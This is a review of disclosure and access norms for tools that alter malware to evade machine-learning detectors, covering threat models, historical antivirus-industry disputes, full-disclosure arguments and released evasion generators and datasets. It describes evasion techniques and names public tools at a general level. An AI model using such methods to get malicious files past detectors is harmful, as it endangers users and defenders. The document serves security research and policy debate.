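# Releasing adversarial attack and evasion tools: disclosure and access norms in AI security research

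## What evasion tools are and what their authors can release

Security researchers test malware detectors partly by writing evasion tools, which are programs that alter a malicious file or other harmful input until a detector lets it through. Companies can use these tools to find weaknesses in the detectors they sell, but criminals can also use them to get past those detectors. Whoever builds one therefore has to decide how much to publish, who may have it and how soon. The disclosure and access norms that guide this decision developed around ordinary software bugs, which a program's maker can usually fix. These norms suit machine-learning detectors less well, because those detectors' mistakes often have no complete fix.

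### How a detector reaches its verdict

A detector is a program, often a trained model, that labels an input as malicious or harmless. Other code typically converts a file into a list of numbers, called features, before the model scores it. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset of 3.2 million files that comes with trained detectors, describes each Windows program by 2,568 numbers. These record properties such as the file's size, how often each byte value occurs and whether certain telltale strings appear.

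The model turns the features into a score s(x) for the file x. The detector flags the file if s(x) reaches a threshold t and passes it otherwise.

Raising t reduces false alarms but lets more malware through. Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a detector for Windows programs and set t at 0.9, where it caught about 90% of the malware and wrongly flagged about 1% of the harmless files. On a computer with 200,000 harmless files, that 1% means 2,000 false alarms, so vendors tend to set t high. At 0.9, about one malicious file in ten passed without any alteration, so a fair evasion rate counts only files that the detector flagged before they were altered.

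The exact value of the threshold t can matter more under attack than in ordinary use. The developers of PDFrate, a detector for malicious PDF files, reported that moving the threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 hardly changed its accuracy, because ordinary files score close to 0 or 1. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) cites that result and adds experiments suggesting that even a slight shift can make evasion considerably harder or easier.

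### Evasion, and why malware is harder to alter than a picture

An evasion attack starts from a malicious file x that the detector flags, and looks for an altered file x′ that does the same harm and scores below t. An adversarial example is a broader notion: any input that someone has altered on purpose so that a trained model misclassifies it. The standard formula comes from image recognition and asks for the smallest change d that produces a wrong label:

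minimise ‖d‖ subject to f(x + d) ≠ y

Here f(x) is the label the model gives to x, y is the true label and ‖d‖ is the size of the change. The original version, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), required a particular wrong label chosen by the attacker, while *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (2015) uses the looser form above, which allows any wrong label. A malware detector has only two labels, so for a malicious x both versions reduce to s(x + d) < t.

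Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, fix how far the attacker may move from the original and look for the lowest score within that distance, rather than the smallest change that gets under the detection threshold. They do so because a defender can catch a file that scores just under the threshold by lowering the threshold slightly.

For a picture the formula is nearly the whole story, because adding small numbers to pixels gives another picture. A program has to run. Change the wrong byte and it crashes, and a crashed piece of malware harms nobody. There is a further obstacle, which Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the inverse feature-mapping problem. An attacker can calculate which features would fool the model, but there may be no working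 file that has those features, and no direct way to build one if it exists. They list four conditions that a real attack must meet:

- The attacker can make the change automatically.
- The harmful behaviour survives.
- The result looks plausible to a human analyst.
- The change withstands routine clean-up, such as the removal of unused code.

A cap on the size of d, which is standard for images, turned out to be less relevant for software.

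No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike, so researchers have to test. Anderson and colleagues used only file changes that ought to have left the program's behaviour alone, but when they ran ten of the evasive files in a virtual machine, eight worked. Getting such details right is slow and accounts for much of the work of building an evasion tool. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a remark to this effect by Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that optimisation takes little effort compared with engineering a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious watermark. An author who publishes a working tool therefore gives others the part that takes the most work.

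An evasion tool, or adversarial example generator, is code or a trained model that produces adversarial examples automatically. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes the usual workflow, in which the tool takes a genuine malware sample and outputs an altered version, and identifies testing and strengthening detectors as the main purpose.

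### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds an adversarial example against a different model, often a substitute they made themselves, and tries it on the target. These definitions follow a survey of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. According to the survey, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, though this figure covers classifiers in general and not malware detectors in particular.

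Because of transfer, a generator built against a research model concerns companies whose products the researchers never attacked. In 2018 Anderson and colleagues uploaded their altered files to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines. For a general sample of malware, the median number of engines that flagged a file fell from 54 of 65 to 26. Random changes, chosen without any training, lowered it to 16, so the engines were reacting to altered files in general and not to anything the generator had learned. Anderson and colleagues caution that the engines on VirusTotal are not the vendors' full products. The result is dated, but some malware still evades every engine without the help of a research tool. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files from 2023 and 2024 that none of VirusTotal's roughly 70 products initially flagged.

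### The ladder of artifacts

An artifact is anything that authors release with a paper. For an evasion attack, the possible artifacts, from least to most usable, are the finding (this detector misses certain altered files), a written description of the method, pseudocode, working code, a trained generator, samples that already evade detection, and a packaged tool that a stranger can install and run.

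Each step up removes some skill that the user would otherwise need. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) describes three hazards of research on faked audio and video that also apply here. An attention hazard alerts people that a technique could be useful to them, and publishing the finding alone carries this risk. A data hazard, such as detailed plans, code or a trained model, helps people who have some technical ability but no access to good researchers. A product hazard is software that can do harm without further development, and it helps people with minimal skill or only a weak motive.

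More dangerous code tends to be more useful to defenders. Code may be a proof of concept, which shows that an attack works but isn't built for routine use, or it may be a complete tool. *Automated Exploit and Security Test Generation* (2025), a review of tools that write attacks on software flaws, also finds that toy proofs of concept carry less risk but are worse at showing how severe a flaw is.

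The order of the ladder is rough, though. On general malware held back from training, Anderson and colleagues' trained generator evaded their detector 24% of the time, compared with 23% for random changes, so releasing the trained model along with the code added almost nothing. Ready-made samples take no skill to send, but each is a fixed file that a vendor with a copy can block. A generator takes more skill to use but keeps producing new files. Public artifacts can also be combined, and two releases that look harmless separately can be dangerous together, as a method paper and somebody else's open detector might be. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the composition problem.

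### What, to whom and when

Every author must decide what to release, to whom, and when, but few discuss these decisions in print. *Automated Exploit and Security Test Generation* found that five of 71 papers mentioned misuse or another ethical concern.

An author can also release part of an artifact. *Mutate to Bypass* (2026), on evading the software that protects company computers, promises a version with three of its least effective techniques. *Whetstones* (2026) publishes a detector, withholds the malware built to train against it, and announces a version of the attack program with the dangerous parts removed rather than switched off. Removing them is sensible because anyone with the source code can strip out a safeguard or turn a switched-off part back on.

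The main alternative to releasing an artifact to everyone is gated access, which limits it to people who have been vetted or have accepted conditions. Pierazzi and colleagues shared their Android attack code with other researchers through a private repository. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), a set of 1,554 prompts, gates its prompt text on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and offers access on request to bona fide researchers doing defensive work. *DroidBreaker* (2026), another attack on Android malware detectors, has public code under a licence that forbids harmful use. A licence is a weaker control than gating because it gives honest users a rule to follow but doesn't stop anyone else from downloading the code.

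Of the choices authors make about a release, timing has the oldest terminology. Full disclosure means publishing the details of a flaw to everyone as early as possible. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) means reporting the flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing after an agreed time. The period before publication is called the embargo. *A Validated Prompt Bank* sets a short window of this sort, giving the maintainers of the four collections from which it drew its prompts fourteen days to review the release before anyone else has access. Delay keeps options open because authors can publish more later but cannot recall what is already out. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this asymmetry the access ratchet.

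### An invented example

In an invented example, a university group builds a generator that alters Windows malware. The group takes 1,000 malicious files that an open research detector and a commercial product both flag, and runs them through the generator. All the altered files still work, but the research detector now fails to flag 900 of them (90%) and the commercial product fails to flag 150 (15%).

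| Artifact | What it would be here | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | The two rates | The vendor and its customers, as a warning; attackers, as a hint that the approach pays |
| Method | A description of the file changes and the search | Researchers and skilled attackers who can build a generator themselves |
| Pseudocode | The search, step by step | The same people, with less guesswork |
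| Code | The untrained generator | Programmers on either side who have malware and a detector to train against |
| Trained generator | The model behind the 90% | Anyone who can run a script and supply malware |
| Ready-made samples | The altered files | The vendor, at once, for testing and blocking; attackers with no skill in evasion, until the vendor blocks them |
| Packaged tool | The generator with an installer and a manual | People with almost no technical skill, and small security teams without a researcher |

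The gap between 90% and 15% is to be expected, because the group could inspect the research detector and trained the generator against it. Commercial products are usually closed, and Apruzzese and colleagues stress that the model is one of several components in such a product. The product may check a file against a list of known signatures before passing it to any model, and a human analyst may review the file afterwards.

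Still, 15% is not small for an attacker who needs only one success. If each altered file had an independent 15% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried ten would have about an 80% chance of at least one success. The true figure would probably be lower, because files altered in the same way tend to fail together.

The group measured the 15% rate with a generator trained against a different target. Somebody with the code and enough access to the commercial product could retrain the generator on that product's outputs, and the rate might rise. In this respect, the code is more dangerous than the trained generator one rung above it. The code is also more useful to other vendors, who could run it against their own detectors.

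People disagree about what the group should do next. Some think it should publish nothing, and the stricter among them think it should never build the generator, because they believe a working evasion method helps attackers more than defenders. Advocates of open release want the paper, the code and the trained generator published at once, so that other researchers can check the result and every defender can use it. Supporters of coordinated disclosure would send the method and the 150 evasive files to the vendor first and publish after an embargo. Others would make the paper open to all but give the generator only to people who pass a check.

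## The case for not creating or publishing evasion methods

The strictest advice for the group in the invented example is to publish nothing, or never to build the generator. For years the antivirus industry gave similar advice to anyone who wrote a new virus or looked for a new way past a scanner, whatever the purpose. Most of its arguments date from 2003 to 2009, when products relied heavily on signatures (patterns that identify known malware). The arguments still apply to evasion tools, though some apply better than others.

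### Why the industry objected

In ABC News' *Security Vendors Slam Defcon Virus Contest*, Roger Thompson of the antivirus company AVG objected that vendors were already processing some 30,000 samples a day and needed no more. Vendors must do as much work on a virus from a laboratory as on one from a criminal, and the work may be wasted. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), a body of vendors and testers, covers this objection in *Issues Involved in the “Creation” of Samples for Testing* (2016), a debate paper it first adopted in 2009. In it, opponents of creating samples warn that vendors might end up writing signatures for files that no customer will ever encounter.

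Users could do little to protect themselves when a new evasion method comes out. In a message quoted in *Re: DefCon 'Race to Zero'* (FitzGerald, 2008), Toralv Dirro of McAfee argued that malware uses ordinary features of the operating system, such as creating files and opening connections, rather than a vulnerability that somebody needs to fix. If he is right, users have no patch to install and can only wait for the vendor to catch up.

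The industry also thought that testers didn't need to create malware. In a retrospective test, a lab freezes a product on, for example, 1 March and then runs it against malware that first appeared in April. This tests how well the product detects malware it has no signatures for, without anyone writing a virus. Testers had plenty of new samples, since AMTSO counted more than 45,000 a day in 2009. Its debate paper also argues against disguising old malware to imitate criminals. If criminals are going to use the same disguise, the tester can wait and use their files. Otherwise, the test doesn't imitate anything criminals do.

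AMTSO endorsed neither side of that debate, but both sides agreed that nobody should ever publish a sample that uses a previously unknown technique, because the sample could serve as a guide for malware authors.

AMTSO's *The Fundamental Principles of Testing*, adopted in 2008 and amended in 2018, prohibits creating malware. It records "unanimous disapproval" of creating new viruses or other malware but accepts that testers may have legitimate reasons to change existing malware. An evasion tool makes such changes, for example by appending bytes or editing the header. In the 2009 debate, one side called any file changed this way a new variant, while the other held that malware is defined by what it does, so a file that does nothing new is not new malware. On the second view, the university group could build its generator and use it in the lab without breaking the rule, but the rule does not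 authorise it to release the results to the public.

### The Calgary course, 2003

In spring 2003 the University of Calgary announced an undergraduate course in which students would write viruses, worms and Trojan horses. John Aycock, who taught it, believed that a computer professional who wants to stop viruses should be able to write one. Virus Bulletin's *School without thought* (2003) reported this view with some scorn.

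AVIEN and AVI-EWS, two linked groups of antivirus professionals, condemned the course in a joint statement quoted in eWeek's *Virus writing course stirs controversy*. They said the internet already held enough viruses for students to take apart, and that a safe program could demonstrate how an infection happens without including the code that reproduces. Jan Hruska, the chief executive of Sophos, said in a statement quoted by IT World Canada that people who had written viruses need not apply to his company for a job.

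Most members of the two groups that raised these objections managed antivirus protection for large numbers of users rather than selling it, and they would have had to clean up after an escaped virus. One Virus Bulletin reader nevertheless attributed the objections to commercial interest, writing that he expected no new long-term solutions from an industry that lived on subscriptions to updates.

The university went ahead with the course. According to *Univ. of Calgary Defends Decision to Offer Virus-Writing Course* (2003), it confined students' work to a closed network in a locked laboratory, let no storage media out, and planned to destroy removable media and scrub the hard drives at the end of the semester. In 2005 it added spam and spyware to the syllabus, and the response was more favorable. The head of SurfControl, a filtering company, said in EDUCAUSE's *University Offers Spam and Spyware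 Writing Course* that he would rather hire an engineer who had already studied such things, nearly the opposite of what Hruska had said.

Supporters of such teaching also point out that no new malware escaped from a later malware course taught by George Ledin at Sonoma State University. This is weak evidence, because Schneier on Security's *Teaching Viruses and Worms* also notes that no student there wrote a virus for a class project.

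### The Consumer Reports test, 2006

Three years later the US magazine Consumer Reports tested how well antivirus products caught malware for which they had no signature. The magazine and a consultancy, Independent Security Evaluators, created 5,500 variants from six categories of known viruses and ran them in a lab against 12 products. Evon Beckford of Consumers Union, the magazine's publisher, defended the method in *AV Vendors Flip Over CU’s ‘Dummy Viruses’*. He said the test modified existing viruses because virus writers, particularly inexperienced ones, usually do the same.

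John Hawes, in Virus Bulletin's *Test company creates malware* (2006), asked why anyone in a responsible position would want to add to the glut of malware. Igor Muttik of McAfee, cited in Sunbelt Blog's *McAfee sheds doubt on Consumer Reports review*, objected that viruses can leak from a lab, that Consumer Reports could not know whether its variants were the kind people would meet in real life, and that there was a more scientific way to measure how well products detect future malware. Sunbelt Blog's *More on ConsumerReportsGate and the state of testing* also questioned whether the modified viruses still worked. This is a fair objection to any evasion test, and Anderson and colleagues ran into the same problem with their altered files.

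The best reply came from Seltzer (2006), a journalist who had tested antivirus products himself. In *Ethics and Virus Testing*, he granted that a careless lab could let a virus escape, but he knew of no infamous case of this happening. He thought people who publish exploits for software flaws had done far more damage to bystanders, yet the industry regarded their work as honourable. He had also tried the retrospective method, but freezing a product's updates for a short time yields too few new samples, and freezing them for longer means testing a product that is months out of date.

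Peter Firstbrook, an analyst at Gartner, called the vendors ridiculous. In separate tests by the lab AV-Comparatives, most products caught around 98% of known viruses, but the best caught only 58% of unknown ones. These results give Firstbrook some support, but they also help the vendors' case, because the tests showed the weakness without Consumer Reports' new variants.

Consumer Reports published its results, but the industry remained unconvinced. Weeks later the magazine was criticized again, this time for testing anti-spyware products with Spycar, a set of programs that only mimic spyware. Virus Bulletin's *Testing patience* (2006) called this damaging to the magazine's credibility. Together, the two complaints ruled out newly made malware as unethical and harmless imitations as invalid, which left testers with only the malware that criminals had already released.

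### Race to Zero, 2008

The third dispute was about evasion itself. In April 2008, *Race to Zero* (Race to Zero Organizers, 2008) announced a contest at DEF CON, the annual hacker convention in Las Vegas. Contestants would modify existing viruses and exploits and upload them to a portal that ran them through several antivirus engines. The first to get a sample past every engine would win the round, and each round would be harder than the last. The organisers wanted to show that some products are much easier to get around than others and, as quoted in WeLiveSecurity's *The Race to Zero* (2008), to call out the poor performers. They promised to keep the modified samples out of circulation.

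Vendors objected anyway. Thompson called the contest "a dumb idea", and Dirro said that researchers had already shown everything such a contest could teach in the early 1990s. However, nearly half the respondents to a poll in Virus Bulletin's *Almost half of users think virus-writing contests are a good idea* (2008) considered these contests a useful way to expose problems with antivirus products, and another 12% thought them harmless fun.

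The contest went ahead in August. Contestants had to get seven viruses, starting with the 20-year-old Stoned, and three exploits past five antivirus engines. BetaNews' *Commercial antivirus software rendered useless in hours* (2008) reports that one team finished in just over two hours. The organisers then presented their findings at DEF CON, in a talk whose abstract described signature-based antivirus as dead.

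Both sides could cite this result. If a small team can beat five engines in an afternoon, the contest gave criminals little new ability and taught specialists little. It could, however, inform customers. The security company SecureWorks predicted before the contest, in a post now on the Sophos site, that embarrassed vendors would improve their products for fear of losing business. The two-hour time also came from people who enter reverse-engineering contests for fun, so it doesn't show how long a criminal without those skills would need. A packaged tool would help such a criminal much more than the news that evasion is possible.

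### Publishing the idea without the code

In *Future Threats* (2007), Aycock and the legal scholar Alana Maurushat returned to the question, asking whether a researcher who has thought of an attack that criminals aren't yet using should tell anyone. Antivirus audiences clearly disapproved. One speaker, whose name is changed in the paper, presented a largely theoretical paper and drew harsh criticism when listeners learned that she had created new malware variants in her secure lab. Cryptographers, by contrast, look for new attacks even when nobody knows how to fix the problem. When Xiaoyun Wang presented attacks on MD5 and other widely used hash functions in 2004, her audience gave her a standing ovation.

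Aycock and Maurushat sort the possibilities by what the researcher does and what the adversary does. Many combinations have no effect, because the adversary never uses the attack or the researcher predicted it wrongly. These are the ones that matter when the adversary does use it:

| Researcher | Adversary | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes | Had the idea independently | Publication gave attackers nothing, and defenders had a chance to prepare |
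| Publishes | Took the idea from the publication | The harm that the antivirus audience feared |
| Knows but stays silent | Has the idea independently | Users face an attack that nobody prepared for |

The first two rows differ in whether someone would have obtained the knowledge without the publication. Aycock and Maurushat think that outsiders generally can't tell, even after an attack, so a researcher shouldn't base the decision solely on the risk of supplying that knowledge. In the last row, they think publishing is right because staying silent is a deliberate choice that leaves users exposed.

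The argument is weaker than it looks, because ignorance cuts both ways. A researcher who can't know whether publication would give an attacker the idea can't know whether the attacker would have had it anyway, and the last row depends on that. Some simple arithmetic shows what has to be true for publication to help. Let p be the chance that attackers would use the method if the researcher stayed silent, and let q be the chance that they use it after publication. Let d be the share of the harm that defenders prevent because they had warning. If the attack would do harm H, silence costs users pH on average and publication costs them q(1 − d)H. Publication is better for users when

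d > 1 − p/q

If p is 0.5 and q is 0.9, defenders must prevent more than 44% of the harm. If p is 0.85 instead, they need to prevent only about 6%. The inequality is a crude form of the offense-defense balance of disclosure, the question of whether publishing a given piece of knowledge helps attackers or defenders more. It leaves out a lot, such as attackers who do more damage with a published method than with their own. Still, it shows why "attackers will find it anyway" is a strong argument for publishing a simple idea but a weaker one for releasing a finished tool. Many people might think of the idea, but far fewer would do the engineering, so releasing the tool widens the gap between p and q.

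Aycock and Maurushat's paper also offers limited support to people who write evasion tools, because it assumes that the researcher releases no code and that defenders can do something about the threat. The paper's test for the second assumption is whether antivirus software, perhaps with minor adjustments, would provide a meaningful defence. An evasion tool consists of code, and it gets past antivirus software. The paper's conclusion therefore supports publishing a method when vendors can respond, but not releasing a tool that applies it.

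The industry's position was less absolute than its public statements. Aycock and Maurushat quote AVIEN's code of conduct, which allowed members to write replicating or destructive code if their research required it, as long as they worked in strictly controlled conditions and never published the code. This rule restricts release, and is much more defensible than a ban on creation.

### Judging each release by its consequences

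*We need to continue the debate on the ethics and perils* (Grooten, 2018), a blog post by the editor of Virus Bulletin, called for more debate about whether security companies should always publish their analyses of malware that governments use. Grooten recalled that Ronald Prins of the Dutch company Fox-IT was widely criticised in 2014 for saying that it had kept quiet about the malware Regin to avoid interfering with American and British intelligence operations. Grooten felt the appeal of total transparency but doubted that publishing was always a good thing. His post supports discussing restraint openly, but it concerns malware analyses rather than evasion tools and does not argue for a ban on evasion research.

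In *Utilitarian Nightmare*, security researcher Adam Caudill proposes judging the release of an attack tool only by its effect on everyone's happiness, with the researcher's own interests counting no more than anyone else's. By this standard, good intentions don't make a harmful release ethical. He suggests questions to ask before releasing a tool, including whether an attacker of average skill could manage without it, whether users have had time to install a patch, whether they could tell without the tool that they are affected, and whether withholding it would give them a false sense of security.

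Several answers to Caudill's questions favor withholding the university group's generator, because an average attacker would struggle to build it and customers have no patch to install. But a release might also push the vendor to improve its product sooner, and the questions don't settle how much weight that deserves. Caudill once published the encryption mistakes in a piece of ransomware, which could have helped victims recover their data but could also have shown the criminals what to fix. He is still not sure he was right. His method can justify withholding a particular tool, but not a general ban.

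### What a ban leaves untested

Vendors sell products on the claim that they stop malware nobody has seen before. In the 2009 debate, supporters of creating samples gave the example of a product whose vendor says it blocks all keyloggers, programs that record what a person types. Criminals may not use a new way to log keys for some time after someone thinks of it, and until they do, only a created sample can test the vendor's claim. Supporters added that if vendors deal with such samples early, the real threat might never emerge. Retrospective tests were also becoming harder to run, because a lab can't freeze a product on a given date if it consults its maker's servers while it scans.

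Researchers can still do much of their testing with real malware. Joyce and colleagues found files that evaded every product on VirusTotal, and they created none of them. Such a collection is a hard test for detectors and doesn't add to the supply of evasive malware. However, it contains only evasion that has already happened, and a detector that does well on it may still fail against someone who studies that detector and adapts. To measure this, a tester has to act as the attacker, which a strict ban on creating evasion methods would forbid.

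### The view in 2026

The rule against creating malware was already weakening by 2017. In *The (testing) world turned upside down*, Harley (2017), of the antivirus company ESET, listed malware creation among the discredited testing practices that were returning.

AMTSO's newest guidance, *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), is considerably softer. It covers products that protect AI agents, AI systems that can use tools and take actions for a user. The June draft accepts attack scenarios that testers create themselves, and normally counts a scenario as valid only if the attack would succeed without the product. Testers must use synthetic or approved data in a controlled environment. If their results could reveal a new attack or a way around a product, they should follow responsible disclosure practice and allow for a remedy before publication, or redact the details.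 The contributors include people from F-Secure, Avira and AV-TEST. Sunbelt Blog had named AV-TEST in 2006 as one of the labs that never created viruses for tests.

According to AMTSO's *Documents* page, AMTSO adopted the guidelines on 2 September 2026, and the 2009 debate paper is now in its archive. The draft excludes ordinary malware testing, so it doesn't repeal the older principle against new malware. But it suggests that many of the same companies are now less concerned about who builds an attack than about who can see it.

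Some researchers show similar restraint by releasing only part of their work, as in *Whetstones* and *Mutate to Bypass*. Some conferences also allow for a decision not to publish.

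## The case for open release

Supporters of open release want the university group to publish everything at once. Their argument grew out of the dispute over disclosing software bugs. For years companies kept flaws secret and, critics say, left many unfixed.

### What happened when bugs stayed secret

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, describes in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007) how companies came to fix security flaws routinely. At first, researchers reported flaws privately, and companies ignored the reports or threatened legal action. Researchers then announced that a flaw existed but withheld the details, and companies called the flaw theoretical. Companies started fixing flaws routinely only when researchers published everything. Schneier attributes this to economic incentives. A flaw mostly hurts users, so the company treats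 it as a publicity problem and acts when the publicity gets bad enough. He accepts that researchers now normally warn the company first, but thinks this works only because they can threaten to publish.

Schneier (2001) had set out the reasoning more fully in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, after Scott Culp of Microsoft called the publication of flaws "information anarchy". Culp named five worms, including Code Red and Nimda, that attackers wrote after researchers had shown how the flaws worked. Schneier agreed that such code does great damage, but replied that attackers sometimes know of a flaw for months or years before the vendor does, and that secrecy had given vendors no reason to fix flaws quickly.

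Schneier pictures the danger from a flaw as a curve over time. It climbs as more people learn of the flaw, jumps when someone writes a tool that needs no skill, and falls after a patch, though never to zero. He calls the area under the curve the window of exposure. If D(t) is the danger at time t, the window is

W = ∫ D(t) dt

and the best policy is the one that makes W smallest. Some made-up numbers show how the argument works. Suppose a secret flaw carries a danger of 1 a month for 24 months, so W is 24. Publication raises the danger to 6 for two months, after which a patch cuts it to 0.2 for the other 22. Then W is 12 + 4.4 = 16.4, and publication wins. But if the vendor's response only halves the danger, from 6 to 3, W is 12 + 66 = 78. Full disclosure therefore depends heavily on how good the fix is, which matters for detectors because they often have no complete one.

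Open release can also help users when a flaw can't be patched. In *Locks and Full Disclosure* (2003), Schneier discusses a weakness in master-key systems that the researcher Matt Blaze had just published. Locksmiths and criminals had known the technique for over a century, but nobody had discussed it in public, and Blaze's paper infuriated the locksmiths. Nobody can send a patch to a lock, but buyers could learn from the paper how weak their locks were. An antivirus customer can use the same kind of information when choosing a product.

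Securosis' *The 3 Dirty Little Secrets of Disclosure* supports full disclosure but urges everyone in the debate to concede that it helps low-skilled attackers. It argues that without full disclosure, many vendors would hide flaws to save the cost of patching them.

Schneier supports publication, but with limits. In 2001 he wanted researchers to give vendors a few weeks' notice, and he opposed publishing flaws in critical systems if the flaws were hard to fix and could cause serious harm. He defended demonstration code because vendors dismiss written descriptions as theoretical and because only working code can confirm that a patch works. But he thought it irresponsible, and possibly criminal, to distribute easy-to-use exploits, and he singled out the people who write virus creation kits. A packaged evasion tool is uncomfortably close to such a kit, so his argument supports releasing working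 code but probably not packaging it with an installer and a manual.

Schneier did think the line was blurry. People vilified Dan Farmer for writing SATAN, a program that looks for weaknesses in networks, and companies later sold similar programs to administrators. When in doubt, he preferred to get information to those who need it, even if criminals get it too.

### Who has time to rebuild an attack

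Publishing an attack method without its code may slow defenders more than attackers. In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) think researchers who withhold code are wrong to count on attackers not rebuilding it. They write about attacks on language-processing models, but their reasoning also applies to malware detectors. Criminals and hostile states have strong reasons to spend time turning a published idea into an attack, while many defenders are too busy sorting through alerts and responding to incidents to rebuild one just to test their own systems.

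Lent and colleagues recommend releasing proof-of-concept code where appropriate. They say researchers who decide against it should explain why and consider whether to publish the attack at all. They also recommend contacting affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication where possible, so their advice doesn't support same-day release of everything.

The claim about time is plausible, but Lent and colleagues don't measure it. They cite a 2022 report by the security company Rapid7, which found that attackers used more than half of widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure. This shows that attackers can move quickly, but the figure counts time from disclosure, so an opponent of publication could cite it too. It also leaves out the flaws that attackers never used. In the earlier inequality, supporters of open release claim that p is almost as large as q. This is more plausible for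 a state agency with its own engineers than for a petty criminal who has never built a tool.

### Checking results that nobody can see

Published code also lets other people check whether a tool does what its developers think it does. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) ran five generators on tens of thousands of malicious files. One was Pesidious, an open-source proof of concept whose developers published no formal evaluation. Košťál and Jureček found two faults in its output that a reader of a written description could not have found. In 2,475 cases it had returned an identical file for different inputs, and in another 502 it hadn't changed the input at all.

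The strongest argument for open code is that it lets other researchers check evasion rates, which are easy to inflate. A generator can have a very high evasion rate even if it breaks the malware or repeats one file that happened to evade detection. But these checks don't always require a public release. Košťál and Jureček got MalwareTotal, one of the five generators they used, by asking its developers, who don't publish the source.

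### Endgame's defence of its releases

In 2019, the security company Endgame published the fullest defence of open release from people who build evasion tools. A week earlier, OpenAI had announced that it would withhold the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and phishing. Endgame had helped OpenAI and others write a report on malicious uses of AI, but it had also released code and models that criminals might use. Its researchers explained why in a statement now titled *Why we release our security research* on the website of Elastic, which Endgame joined later that year.

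One of the releases was a malware gym, an environment in which a program learns by trial and error which changes get a malicious file past a detector. Anderson and colleagues had used it for the 2018 experiments described earlier. Endgame conceded that this was attack research but gave several reasons for releasing it. The researchers had published the best defence they knew of along with the attack. The detector they attacked was only a "likeness" of commercial products, so they saw the work as an early warning rather than the disclosure of a serious vulnerability. Criminals would have to work hard to make the attack succeed in practice, and they had much easier and cheaper ways past a company's defences.

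The other release was EMBER, a 2018 benchmark with features from 1.1 million Windows programs, the code that extracts them and trained detectors. EMBER's data consists of numbers that describe files, so downloading it doesn't give anyone malware. Endgame worried about releasing the model, because publishing something close to the source code of a modern detector can help an attacker. Its researchers accepted that risk but thought that other researchers and defenders needed to see where such detectors were strong and weak. Open release also guards against a familiar problem in machine learning, where people report impressive results from overtrained models or hand-picked examples.

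Endgame drew four principles from these decisions:

- Before a release, invite debate that includes people with no stake in it, who can think through the worst cases afresh.
- Follow established responsible disclosure practice, which means notifying affected parties early, giving them generous time and acting in good faith.
- Expect public argument and criticism, and welcome it as a check.
- Give other authors the benefit of the doubt about their decisions to release or withhold, because they may know things that outsiders don't.

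These are sensible rules for making a decision, but they don't determine what the decision should be, and a team could follow all four and still release something dangerous. The rule about notifying affected parties is also hard to apply to a generator built against a research model, because no particular product has a flaw to report, even though the generator may work on dozens of products. For the gym, Endgame claimed only to have followed the spirit of responsible disclosure.

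Endgame's claim that attackers already have easier methods would justify many releases if it were true. A published tool helps an attacker only if using it takes less effort than the easiest existing way past a product. The gym's own results give the claim some support. Across all the malware collections tested, the most consistently effective change was compressing the program with UPX, a free and ordinary packing tool, which an attacker could do without any machine learning. But if vendors get better at stopping the easy methods, a tool that was once too much trouble may become worth using, and by then its developers can't take it back.

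Endgame also conceded that not every model has to be readily available for the field to advance. It said that an author who thinks a model might be dangerous should be able to submit it for review, and that if the reviewers confirm the science and agree about the danger, the author should publish a report that includes a way to reduce the harm. Endgame admitted that a state could rebuild the full GPT-2, but didn't think this was a reason to give it to every unskilled attacker on the internet.

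This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that attackers will get the method anyway. Endgame treated generated text and images as a special case because they fool people, who can't be patched like software. A detector's mistakes often can't be fully fixed either, so the same exception could apply to a good enough evasion generator. Endgame could reasonably answer that its gym wasn't good enough to qualify, but stronger tools would still be open to the review it proposed.

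### The libraries that followed

Other researchers built on both releases. Pesidious attacks a detector that came with the gym. MAB-Malware, another generator that learns by trial and error, comes as a ready-made software package and can target a research detector or a commercial antivirus product. SecML Malware is a code library containing several evasion attacks that researchers can run or adapt. EMBER became a standard benchmark and target. Three of the five generators that Košťál and Jureček ran, including MAB-Malware, were built to evade it or can be set to do so.

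Public code of this kind is often hard to use. Of the tools Košťál and Jureček tried, only MAB-Malware ran without changes. Others depended on outdated software, and the researchers also had to deal with bugs and programs that froze in the middle of a run. They wrote their own system to run thousands of batches and restart the ones that stalled. A criminal who downloaded the same code would face the same obstacles, which makes its release less dangerous, but the obstacles also make the code less useful to small security teams, who are supposed to be among the main beneficiaries.

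### Releasing the altered files themselves

Those difficulties are one reason Košťál and Jureček also released the generators' output in May 2026. Their dataset contains 44,347 altered malicious files sorted by malware family and 33,596 sorted by type. They argue that generators are complicated to set up and need a lot of computing power, and that collections of real malware are scarce. They say they know of no other large collection of adversarial examples made from real malware. They hope defenders will train detectors on the files, and include detection scores so researchers can choose the files they need.

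The reported evasion rates are very high, but the target was weak. The tested version of EMBER missed the altered versions of 98.35% of the 18,750 files it had originally flagged in the family set, and of 92.20% of the 25,204 it had flagged in the type set. But it had flagged only 42.1% of the unaltered files in the family set. Its successor, EMBER2024, flagged 97.6% of those unaltered files, and the generators that Košťál and Jureček used against it had little success. Most of the ten leading antivirus products they examined also resisted the altered files.

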